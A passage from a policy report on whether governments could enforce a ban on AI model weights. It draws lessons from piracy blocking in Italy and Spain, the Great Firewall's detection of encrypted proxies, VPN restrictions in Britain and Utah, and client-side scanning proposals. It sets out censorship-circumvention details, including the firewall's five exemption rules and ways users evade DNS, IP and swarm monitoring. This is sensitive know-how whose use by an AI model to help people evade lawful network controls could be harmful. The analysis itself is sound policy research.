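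A jury agreed in 2019 and awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works. The appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which meant that Cox shared the blame for its customers' copying (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*).

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too. All nine justices agreed on the result, though Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the main opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the test quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged the copying or sold a service "tailored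 to infringement". Cox had done neither. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that failing to disconnect accused customers was not enough.

An American provider is therefore not liable for contributory infringement merely because it keeps serving a customer after receiving many notices about them. The decision interprets existing copyright law, so Congress could still impose a stricter duty. For now, American providers are under much less pressure to act on what monitors find than they were under the 2019 verdict.

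### Blocking by name and by address

Several European countries order internet providers to block the source of the material, which does not require identifying users. Providers can block a site's domain name, but users can get around this by switching to a public DNS resolver. Providers can also block the site's IP address, which may be the only option against a pirate app that connects directly to a server without using a domain name.

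Blocking an address can block unrelated sites, because many sites share addresses. Companies such as Cloudflare relay traffic between websites and their visitors to protect the sites from attack and speed up delivery. A visitor's browser connects to one of Cloudflare's addresses and names the site it wants, and Cloudflare passes the request to that site. An internet provider that blocks the address therefore blocks every site that uses it. A Cloudflare executive says in TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* that some addresses serve hundreds of thousands of domains, or even millions.

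Other hosting companies give each customer a separate address, and blocking one does little harm to other customers. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared five security blocklists with records of where sites were hosted and found that almost half of the listed addresses had only one domain. However, pirates who know that the authorities block by address have good reason to choose a shared one.

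### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy's system, Piracy Shield, began in February 2024. A copyright owner enters an IP address or domain name on a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM, and every Italian internet provider must block it within 30 minutes. The owner has to file evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the provider checks it before the block takes effect. Within a month, blocking one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024 a copyright owner reported a domain name that supports Google Drive and YouTube, and providers cut off both services for several hours.

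AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, uses a copy leaked online, checked against two websites where the public can look up single entries. By June 2025 the list had included 10,918 IP addresses and more than 42,000 domain names. Almost 99 percent of the addresses were still on it, although football streams last only a couple of hours.

The researchers then looked for other sites that shared the same addresses or relied on them for services such as email, and found 7,114 domain names. They opened each of the 1,931 that responded, judged 617 to be streaming sites and could not classify 804. The other 510 were unrelated to streaming and included the sites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Blocks on 131 addresses accounted for 508 of these. Another 665 unrelated sites had been affected earlier. Domains affected in this way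 remained so for about 320 days on average.

Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but they have to discover the block first. A Portuguese hosting company lost email contact with its Italian customers and rented a new address to fix the problem, without learning that Piracy Shield had caused it.

Many of the streamers moved to other addresses. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could follow over time, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. Internet providers' own directories still blocked the names, so moving helped mainly customers who had switched to a public directory.

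### Spain's match-day blocks

In December 2024 a Barcelona court ruled that internet providers must block IP addresses that carry pirated matches of LaLiga, Spain's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025, and within weeks LaLiga's president reportedly said that about 3,000 addresses were being blocked every weekend. Most providers start the blocks shortly before kick-off and lift them shortly after the final whistle.

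The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit whose volunteers test which sites their home internet provider blocks, measured the effect of Spain's blocking of IP addresses during football matches between January and June 2026. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that in a typical match hour, blocks on between 4 and 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. Cloudflare accounted for 90 percent of the domains affected over the whole period. Blocking one address belonging to Squarespace, which builds and hosts websites, affected 18,592 domains. The websites of Amnesty International in Ireland, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo were all unreachable at some point because of the blocks.

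| | Italy: Piracy Shield | Spain: LaLiga blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the targets | Copyright owners | LaLiga and its broadcaster Telefónica |
| How long a block lasts | Until AGCOM lifts it | Usually the length of the match |
| Period measured | February 2024 to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| Addresses blocked | 10,918 | 7,441 |
| Other sites affected | 1,175 that researchers confirmed by hand | About 554,500 domains, which include some pirate sites |

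The last row does not show that Spain's system is hundreds of times worse, because the two studies counted differently. Sommese and colleagues counted only working sites that they had checked and found to be unrelated to streaming, while OONI counted every domain on a blocked address from a list of 9.2 million, including many with few Spanish visitors. OONI also had no record of which sites were at which address before 4 May, so it applied its earliest scan to the matches before that date. But it could detect blocks only on addresses that its volunteers happened to test, so its count of blocked addresses is too low. Its hourly figures are more reliable, because they rest on a few heavily shared addresses that volunteers tested repeatedly.

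One provider, Digi, instead answered in place of the real site when customers tried to reach a blocked address, and presented a certificate that browsers do not accept. Kazakhstan tried the same technique to read its citizens' traffic. At Digi it worked as a block, because Digi could have read only the traffic of customers who clicked past the browser's warning. OONI found 7,334 addresses affected in this way, nearly all of its total.

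### The fine on Cloudflare

Cloudflare also runs a free public directory, 1.1.1.1. Heise online's *Cloudflare record fine* reports that in February 2025 AGCOM ordered the company to block more than 15,000 domain names and addresses, because Italians were using the directory to get round the blocks. Cloudflare refused, arguing that filtering a worldwide directory would slow it down, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*.

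AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.2 million, or 1 percent of its global turnover. Biondi's *Online piracy, Agcom fines Cloudflare more than 14 million* reports that one AGCOM commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine, and that Cloudflare received it on 8 January 2026. Cloudflare complains in *Standing up for the open Internet* that AGCOM decided on the fine less than a week after a court had told it to hand over the records behind its blocking orders. The administrative court for Lazio upheld the fine on 17 July 2026, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* quotes Cloudflare's promise to appeal.

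The court also accepted that AGCOM may give orders to directory and VPN companies anywhere in the world, reasoning that the harm occurs in Italy. AGCOM may be unable to make all of them comply, according to TecnoAndroid's *Piracy Shield, il TAR estende i blocchi a VPN e DNS esteri*. In Spain, LaLiga and Telefónica reportedly obtained similar orders in February 2026 telling NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 sites, and both companies said nobody had notified them of the case. TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams* reports that Cloudflare has taken its objections to Spain's Constitutional Court.

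These cases give critics of AI controls some of their best evidence. Each time users found a way round a block, the authorities extended the orders to the companies that provided the workaround, first the public directories and then the VPNs. This enforcement has not required anyone to read private messages, but Italy now claims authority over foreign firms to protect football broadcasts.

### Whether blocking works

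The evidence that blocking reduces piracy is weaker than the evidence of the harm. LaLiga claims to have cut piracy of its matches in Spain by as much as 60 percent, having earlier said 40 percent. TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* describes such results as possible, at least for short periods, but LaLiga is not a neutral source. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reports that independent researchers in Italy who studied internet traffic during Piracy Shield's first year found signs of a reduction. A later TorrentFreak article, *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts*, reports a limited effect on piracy rates and rising losses for broadcasters. In the Netherlands, a study that Sommese and colleagues cite found that blocking The Pirate Bay, a well-known torrent index, did not change the share of the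 population using it.

Blocking probably works better against streams of live football than against films. A viewer who misses 20 minutes of a match has lost much of what he wanted, while someone looking for a film can try another site the next day.

Italy has also pursued sellers and their customers. The economy minister told parliament that between February 2024 and August 2026 the authorities blocked 139,000 sites and the finance police fined 3,359 users, according to Calcio e Finanza's *Pirateria, in poco più di due anni oscurati 139mila siti* (2026). In one operation police seized 24 servers, traced the money and identified about 1,000 viewers. In another they identified more than 2,200 people who had bought illegal subscriptions. Pirates who charge for access have customers and payments that police can trace, unlike people who give files away.

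### From films to model weights

If someone put a banned model into a public swarm, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, a government could identify the users the way film studios do. It could join the swarm, list the IP addresses and ask internet providers for names, without breaking any encryption. Large models would make this easier, since a user who needs a day to download a terabyte stays on the list all day. But users could hide their addresses with a VPN, or get the file from a friend over an encrypted connection, which would leave no swarm to join. Some users moved to private groups after the lawsuits against music sharers.

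Blocking carries over less well to AI models. Viewers of a pirated match need the stream until the end, so a block at half-time still cuts off the second half. A user needs to download a model only once and can then run it offline for years. A 15-gigabyte model takes about two minutes to download on a fast connection, so a 30-minute blocking deadline would be too slow to stop it.

Notices and blocks could still do a good deal to keep a banned model out of ordinary businesses, which have known addresses and reputations to protect. But governments worry most about the few people who might use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Hadopi caught about three in ten of the people it warned sharing files again. Film studios could count that as a success, because they lose roughly one sale for each person who would otherwise have paid, and so gain a lot if most pirates stop after one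 letter. But the people a weapons rule is meant to stop are likely to be among those who ignore the letter, and any one of them can pass the model on to others.

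## China's Great Firewall and the monitoring of encrypted traffic

When friends share an AI model over an encrypted connection, the network's operator can still record a lot about the transfer. China's censors have acted on such records for years. Their filtering system, the Great Firewall, examines traffic between China and the rest of the world, and its treatment of encrypted connections is the best available evidence of what a determined state can do with them.

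### Clues in traffic that nobody can read

A network operator can see the size, direction and timing of every packet, as well as the server's name, which most connections still reveal. A large download appears as a long run of full packets coming in, with tiny acknowledgements going out. A video call sends a steady stream both ways, and web browsing produces a burst each time the reader clicks. The operator can add up these records over a month to find how much data each customer exchanged with each address.

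The opening message also helps to identify the software that sent it, because different programs offer different lists of encryption methods. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2012 China and Ethiopia detected Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit, because its software sent an unusual list.

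Traffic classification uses such clues to sort connections into types like video, web browsing or VPN. Because the result is always a guess, a classifier will miss some of the traffic it is looking for and flag some innocent traffic. Loosening it to catch more usually increases the false flags.

### The rule of November 2021

People in China who want to reach blocked sites often use a proxy, a server abroad that relays their traffic. Tools such as Shadowsocks and VMess encrypt everything they send to the proxy from the first byte, so the whole connection looks like random data to an observer. TLS, by contrast, begins with a partly unencrypted handshake. The tools' designers reasoned that censors would struggle to write a rule to block traffic with no recognisable features.

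From May 2019 the firewall detected Shadowsocks in two steps. It flagged connections whose first packet had a suspicious length and degree of randomness, then sent test messages to the server to see whether it behaved like a proxy. Developers made their servers resist the tests, and by September 2020 the tools were working again. On 6 November 2021, two days before a major meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, users reported a new wave of blocking. This time the firewall cut connections in real time and sent hardly any test messages.

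Wu and colleagues worked out the new rule from outside. They rented servers in Beijing and San Francisco, sent made-up data from one city to the other and recorded what arrived. After cutting a connection, the firewall dropped whatever the same computer sent to the same port of that server for up to three minutes, so five failed attempts in a row confirmed a block. By changing the data a little at a time, the researchers found five conditions, any one of which let a connection through:

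1. The first packet has clearly more or clearly fewer ones than zeros. A byte is eight bits, and random data averages four ones per byte. The firewall passed packets that averaged 3.4 or fewer, or 4.6 or more.
2. The packet's first six bytes are printable characters, meaning the letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard.
3. More than half of its bytes are printable.
4. It contains a run of more than 20 printable bytes.
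5. It begins like TLS or HTTP, the ordinary protocols of the web.

The firewall treated any traffic that met none of these conditions as a proxy. This let the censors list some easily checked signs of ordinary traffic without defining what a proxy looks like. However, the firewall could mistake an unusual program for a proxy if its traffic showed none of those signs. A Chrome browser's opening message easily passed, with an average of 1.56 one bits per byte, but text in Chinese characters did not.

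### Mistakes, and how the censors limited them

To estimate how much ordinary traffic the rule would block, the researchers applied it to a copy of the traffic entering and leaving the University of Colorado Boulder. Between July and September 2022 they checked 1.7 billion connections, and the rule would have blocked 9.7 million of them, about 0.6 percent.

Few people on an American campus need to get past Chinese censorship, so Wu and colleagues took these to be mistakes. Random data should almost never repeat, but the 9.7 million connections had only 442,928 different six-byte openings, and one opening accounted for 479,000 connections. This supports their view, since it points to ordinary programs that start every connection the same way. The researchers also sent each opening, followed by random data, through the real firewall. It blocked all but one, which suggests that they had reconstructed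 the rule well. The 0.6 percent estimate is less certain for China, where outgoing traffic may come from a different mix of programs.

Proxy connections are so rare that a rule with a 0.6 percent error rate, if it covered all traffic, would mostly affect people who weren't using them. The censors kept the rule narrow. They examined only the first packet of data in connections that began in China, ignored UDP, a protocol that many video calls use, and applied the rule only to certain destinations. The researchers tested 5.5 million addresses around the world and found no effect on 98 percent of them. The affected networks belonged to companies such as DigitalOcean and Linode, which rent servers to individuals and so attract people who set up proxies. Even there, the firewall acted on only about 26 percent of the connections that matched the rule.

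The firewall acts on only one connection in four but still catches most proxy users, because they open many connections. Somebody who opens ten has about a 95 percent chance of triggering a block, and then loses contact with the server for minutes. The same odds apply to an innocent program that reconnects often, so acting on only a quarter of connections protected ordinary users less than it first appears. Wu and colleagues see this restraint as support for an older view that censors care more about avoiding mistakes than about catching everyone.

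The researchers shared their findings with the makers of the blocked tools, who began changing their software in January 2022. The changes still worked in February 2023. In a later talk with the same title, Wu says this form of blocking ended on 15 March 2023, two days after the close of the parliamentary session that gave Xi Jinping a third term as president. The talk's timeline lists other waves of blocking alongside party meetings and anniversaries. The censors may tolerate more mistakes at sensitive times, but nobody outside the system can confirm that.

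### Filtering equipment for sale

Governments outside China can buy similar equipment, instead of developing their own, from Geedge Networks, a company that the Great Firewall's architect Fang Binxing helped found. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), reporters and researchers from groups including Amnesty International and the Tor Project spent almost a year reading more than 100,000 of the company's leaked internal documents. They published their findings in September 2025.

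The main product, Tiangou Secure Gateway, uses deep packet inspection to filter sites, slow down services, block VPNs and black out the internet, according to Lantern. Two other modules let security agencies run searches on VPN users and turn the results into new blocking or monitoring rules. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that foreign customers receive new features as software updates, so a method that Chinese officials have tested at home can later appear in another country.

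Kazakhstan became the first customer for Geedge's system in 2018, and Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan also bought it. Browser makers later blocked the Kazakh government's certificate, but they cannot stop filtering by metadata in the same way. Geedge claims more than 40 internet service providers as clients.

In Pakistan, Geedge took over the national filtering system from Sandvine, a Western supplier, and apparently reused some of Sandvine's hardware. Lantern dates Sandvine's departure to 2023, links it to American sanctions and concludes that such sanctions merely make room for Chinese suppliers. Pakistan is a single case, but it suggests that a state that already has the hardware can replace its supplier without starting again. In Myanmar, OONI found the anti-censorship tool Psiphon barely usable from June 2024 to March 2025, but its measurements cannot establish whose equipment was responsible.

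Geedge also worked inside China, including in Xinjiang, where the authorities have cracked down on Uyghurs and other minorities for years. The Globe and Mail read minutes of a 2024 meeting that described stopping people from getting around the region's internet controls as part of a "long-term struggle and technical confrontation".

Since 2019, Russian law has required internet providers to install filtering equipment that the state regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies and controls remotely. When the regulator slowed down Twitter in March 2021, its rule matched any server name containing "t.co", Twitter's short address, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com.

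### Restrictions on VPNs

VPNs conceal both server names and traffic types, so a state that filters by these has to decide what to do about VPNs. Since 2017, China has allowed only approved companies to offer VPN connections across its border. A Russian law from the same year requires VPN companies to block the sites on the state's blacklist.

Britain has considered a milder measure than China's, credit card checks for VPN users. Since July 2025 its Online Safety Act has required sites to check users' ages before showing material harmful to children, and a VPN can make a British user appear to be abroad. *UK government says it is exploring credit card checks for VPN users*, an article by Phelps for the partisan outlet Rebel News, reports that Ofcom, the regulator, put daily VPN use at 2.2 million in July 2026, up from 1.2 million before the age checks began. Ofcom said its evidence did not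 yet show that children were behind the rise.

In January 2026 the House of Lords voted 207 to 159 to ban VPNs for under-18s, as TechRadar's *UK government targets VPNs in new online safety consultation* reports. The government preferred to consult the public. An Act passed in April gave ministers the power to make internet providers restrict children's access to certain services, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted*. But in July the UK government responded to the consultation by saying, "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs". Companies and campaigners had warned that age checks would put adults' privacy at risk and send children to riskier VPNs that ignored the rule.

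The government also had its own study of more than 2,000 children, *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan*, about a quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN, mostly for privacy, and only around 7 percent of children used one to reach restricted material. Nearly half of those who got around an age check had entered a false date of birth. Children may be reluctant to admit breaking rules, so the 7 percent figure could be too low, but the same reluctance would affect their answers about false birth dates.

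The decision may not last, because the government reserved the right to act later. In evidence that a Lords committee published on 24 November 2026, it said it was "exploring potential options such as verification through a credit card", while "not pursuing age restrictions". Only adults can hold credit cards, so unless the check stays optional, it seems to amount to an age restriction. Phelps points out that a card would also link a tool that people use for anonymity to a name and a bank. VPN companies expect the argument to return when the ban on social media for under-16s starts in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act*.

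Utah went further, and its law was challenged in court. Engadget's *Utah won't enforce VPN age-verification law until legal challenge resolves* explains that in March 2026 Utah became the first American state to pass a law aimed at VPN use. The law left people free to use VPNs but required pornography sites to check the age of anyone physically in Utah, wherever the visitor's traffic appeared to come from. It also barred the sites from encouraging visitors to use a VPN. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned that a site unable to locate VPN users might block every known VPN address or check the age of every visitor in the world.

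Aylo, which owns Pornhub and had blocked Utah addresses since 2023, sued. The state's lawyers argued that a site could estimate where a visitor was from using clues such as time zone, language and currency. Judge David Barlow replied that the law made no allowance for reasonable effort. In effect it held sites responsible for every mistake about a visitor's location, according to Biometric Update's *Utah’s VPN age check provision blocked over strict geolocation standard* (2026). KUER's *Federal judge blocks Utah's VPN update* (2026) reports that neither side disputed that perfect location is impossible. On 24 September 2026 Barlow suspended the location rule, finding that it probably placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce.

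Utah began enforcing the rest of the law on 2 November, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but the location rule remains suspended, according to TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks* (2026). Alajaji (2026), in *Court Agrees with EFF*, says the suspended rule demands the impossible. The constitutional doctrine that Barlow applied limits the states, so Congress could pass a similar rule for websites that host AI models without facing that objection. Complying would still be difficult, because Hugging Face cannot reliably tell where a VPN user is either.

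### Looking for a model download

Detecting a forbidden model by monitoring traffic would be harder than detecting a proxy. The Chinese censors wanted to recognise a type of connection, and a model download uses the same type of connection as any other large download. Their 2021 rule would have allowed a download from Hugging Face because it begins with a TLS handshake.

Download volume is a better clue for the largest models. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, which few households download in a day, but someone who reinstalls a dozen 130-gigabyte games on a new computer downloads the same amount. A 15-gigabyte model is smaller than many single games, so its volume would not stand out.

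The exact size of an encrypted download could help a monitor guess which model it contains. Hugging Face lists the size of each file, and encryption adds only a small and fairly predictable amount. If a customer connected to the site and then received the right number of bytes, a monitor would have good reason to suspect a particular model. This works only if the customer downloads a complete copy of a known version from a known site without a VPN. Compressed and altered versions differ in size from the original.

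Even a very good detector would accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose that a country has 50 million internet lines and that people on 5,000 of them download a forbidden model in a given month. The detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all other lines. It then raises 4,500 correct alarms and, from the 49,995,000 innocent lines, about 50,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

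4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 49,995) ≈ 8 percent,

so about eleven alarms in twelve point to someone who did nothing forbidden. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4,500 | 50,000 | 8% |
| The detector catches every forbidden download | 5,000 | 50,000 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.6% of innocent lines | 4,500 | 300,000 | 1.5% |
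| It wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent lines | 4,500 | 5,000 | 47% |
| Only 50 lines download the model | 45 | 50,000 | 0.09% |
| The state checks only 500,000 lines, which include all 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

Catching more of the guilty hardly changes the result, because innocent lines are so numerous that they cause nearly all the alarms. Governments worry most about a few people who want a model for an attack. The case of 50 downloads is closest to that, and it produces more than a thousand false alarms for each correct one.

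The last row follows the Chinese censors' approach of looking only where the targets are likely to be. A state might, for instance, check only lines that had connected to a site known to carry the model. The improvement is large, but it assumes that everyone who downloads the model is in this smaller group. The check would miss people who used a VPN or got the file from a friend, and they probably took the ban most seriously.

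A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per line is also hard to achieve. The 0.6 percent that Wu and colleagues measured was a rate per connection, and a household can easily open 10,000 connections in a month. If each connection had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, about 1 percent of innocent lines would cause one in any given month, ten times the rate in the example.

False alarms would have worse consequences under a ban on a model than they do at the Great Firewall, where an innocent user loses a connection for a few minutes and no official has to investigate. Spending only an hour on each of the 54,500 monthly alarms would require about 340 full-time investigators. The state could avoid that expense by cutting off flagged lines automatically, but about 50,000 innocent customers would then lose their internet access every month.

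## Scanning private messages: the European Union's proposal and the British order to Apple

A government might learn from traffic records that two people exchanged 15 gigabytes one evening, but not whether they sent a model or a wedding video. If they used end-to-end encryption, and the government doesn't want to seize or hack their devices, it has two ways to find out. It can make the company that runs the service keep a means of decrypting the data, which was the idea behind the Clipper chip. Or it can require client-side scanning, which checks the content on the user's device.

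Britain has ordered Apple to keep a means of decrypting data, which is mostly useful once the police have a suspect, because somebody has to decide whose data to open. The European Union has argued since 2022 about client-side scanning, which supporters want to use to find images of child sexual abuse. Scanning checks everybody's content to find suspects, so it is closer to what a state would need to find unknown copies of a banned model.

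### Apple's plan to check photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that its phones and tablets would check the photos that American users stored in iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) outlines the system, and a security review from the same month (Apple, 2021) gives more detail.

1. Child-protection organisations would supply short codes computed from images they had confirmed as abuse. One of them was the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. Apple would keep only codes that came from at least two organisations under different governments, encrypt the list and build the same copy into every device's operating system.
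2. When someone uploaded a photo to iCloud, the device would compute a code for it. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Apple's NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, designed to give the same code to a copy that someone has cropped, resized or turned black and white.
3. The device would compare this code with the list, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection that hides the result from the device and its owner.
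4. It would then seal the result and a small version of the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload this with the photo.
5. Each matching voucher would supply one share of a secret. Apple's servers could put the secret together only when an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches, and even then they could open only the vouchers that matched.
6. Apple's staff would look at the small versions. If they saw abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

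The threshold was the main safeguard against false accusations. Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photos that contained no abuse and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. The table applies that rate to 100 million hypothetical accounts with 10,000 photos each.

| Matches needed before Apple can look | Chance that an innocent account reaches it | Innocent accounts flagged |
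|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 17 |
| 30 | practically zero | 0 |

Apple aimed to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion, and on these assumptions a threshold of 30 would achieve that even for a library of several million photos. The calculation treats false matches as independent, which is a little optimistic. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures could get 40 false matches at once. An Apple employee would then see that the pictures were harmless and close the matter, but only after looking at a stranger's private photos.

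Apple could not check which images the codes on the list stood for, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold such images. In its review, Apple openly assumed that other pictures might get onto the list, by mistake or because somebody forced an organisation to add them. The two-government rule and the human reviewers would probably have protected against one corrupt organisation or one government acting alone. They offered much less protection against a law that ordered Apple to change the rules, because NeuralHash compares pictures without regard to what they show, and would match a protest poster as easily as an illegal image.

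Apple also limited the check to photos being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone could have avoided it by turning off iCloud Photos. This made the plan milder than its critics sometimes suggested, but also easy for informed criminals to evade.

Apple had postponed the system by early September 2021, according to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*, and later scrapped it without ever putting it into service. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, links to his December 2022 post on Apple's decision to abandon it.

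### What the experts and the child-protection groups say

Several of the cryptographers who had opposed key recovery in 1997 repeated their objections to government access in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Client-side scanning seems to avoid those objections because nobody has to store a key that opens everyone's messages. But according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that it is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. The encryption remains intact, but a third party inspects the message before it is encrypted.

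According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection organisation, argued in November 2025 that matching known images works well, that companies already do it and that it protects users' privacy. Apple's figures support the claim about accuracy, at least for ordinary photos. But neither Apple's error rate nor the IWF's argument applies to software that looks for new images, or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. That software has no list to compare with, so it has to judge what a picture shows or what a conversation means.

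Supporters of wider scanning say that scanning only for known images would miss too much. In late 2025 a coalition of child-rights groups called for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. In the EU negotiations, Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This is good evidence of a serious problem, but TikTok can already read what people post publicly, so it is little evidence about private encrypted messages.

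### The EU's proposal of 2022

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed its regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents named Chat Control. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that hosting companies, messaging services and app stores would have to assess whether abusers might use them and reduce the risk, for example by checking users' ages. If that was not enough, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which would make the company scan the content its users shared, looking for abuse images or signs of grooming.

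A detection order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming. It had to be targeted and use the least intrusive technology available, and both companies and users could appeal against it. Despite these limits, an order could cover users whom nobody suspected of anything, because it would apply to a service.

The proposal included end-to-end encrypted services. An operator that received an order would have had to scan messages on its users' devices or give up the encryption. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude encrypted communications. It also wanted each order to have a time limit, be used only as a last resort and be approved by a judicial authority.

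The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took two years longer to reach a position. Successive chairs tried to limit the orders to high-risk services, or to scan on the device only with the user's consent, but could not win over enough governments. On 30 October 2025 Denmark, which then held the chair, admitted that the governments could not agree on a compromise. It proposed to drop mandatory detection orders and let companies keep scanning voluntarily. The Council adopted a mandate along those lines on 26 November.

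Critics still objected to the new text. Ken Macon, whom Tsai quotes, argued that it would reward or penalise companies according to whether they scanned, so scanning would be expected even without an order. He may be right, but a company that is only under pressure can still refuse, as Signal presumably would.

### How the temporary rules lapsed and came back

EU privacy law forbids services to scan private messages, even voluntarily, without an exemption. A temporary regulation provided one in 2021, but the European Parliament refused to extend it in March 2026, and the exemption expired on 3 April.

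The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office complained about the gap, and the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, pushed for another attempt. When the Parliament voted on 9 July, more members opposed the Council's text than supported it, by 314 to 276 according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*. The text survived because rejection at that stage of the procedure needed an absolute majority of 360. Mondaq's totals are different but also fall short of 360.

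Members did add restrictions. The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reports that the new exemption excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover a message that is still unencrypted on the sender's phone, which is when client-side scanning would take place. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the expired rules had allowed such scanning.

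The Council accepted the changes on 23 July, and the exemption now runs until 3 April 2028. It lets companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft search messages that they can already read on their own servers. A person must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it.

### The dispute in late 2026

Negotiators then turned to the permanent law. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported in June that they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. They had yet to settle who could search unencrypted messages and whose messages could be searched. The sixth round of talks ended in late September without a decision, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

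At least nine governments want companies to be free to search all users' messages for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. The Parliament wants to limit searches to particular users and known images, and to require a judge's permission. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, quotes the Green negotiator Markéta Gregorová as saying that a law permitting mass surveillance would not survive in court. Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers also consider untargeted scanning of communications unlawful.

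Ireland, which chairs the Council, circulated a new proposal on 27 November. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*, a summary of a report by heise, says the proposal would make voluntary scanning permanent and add compulsory orders against individual users or parts of a service. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the voluntary rules would no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this change could let companies scan messages on users' devices.

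Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, called the offer ridiculous because the Parliament had asked for targeted searches instead of mass scanning and would now get both. The governments' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 2 December 2026, and the negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considered that far from certain. If they fail, the temporary rules stay in force until 2028.

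In more than four years, the EU has not required anybody to scan an encrypted message, even though almost everyone supports the purpose of catching people who abuse children. A government that wanted the same power to find AI models would have a much weaker case to put to voters. But the proposal of November 2026 shows that a provision can return after both the Parliament and the Council have rejected it.

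### The British order to Apple

Britain issued its order to Apple in secret. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* dates Apple's notice to January 2025. The *Washington Post* revealed it on 7 February.

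The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to a customer's backups and photos only on the customer's own devices. Without it, Apple can decrypt this data and hand it over when the law requires. Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings* describes the notice as extending the existing powers of access to people who used this setting. The Home Office argues it needs access to data stored by Apple's customers anywhere in the world to fight terrorism and child abuse.

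Apple responded by withdrawing the setting from Britain. Its statement lists ten kinds of data that lose the option of end-to-end encryption, including backups, photos, notes and voice memos. Another 15 kinds, such as saved passwords and health records, remain end-to-end encrypted, as do iMessage and FaceTime. Apple could not switch the setting off for people who already used it, so it said it would give them time to switch it off themselves, which they would have to do to keep their iCloud accounts.

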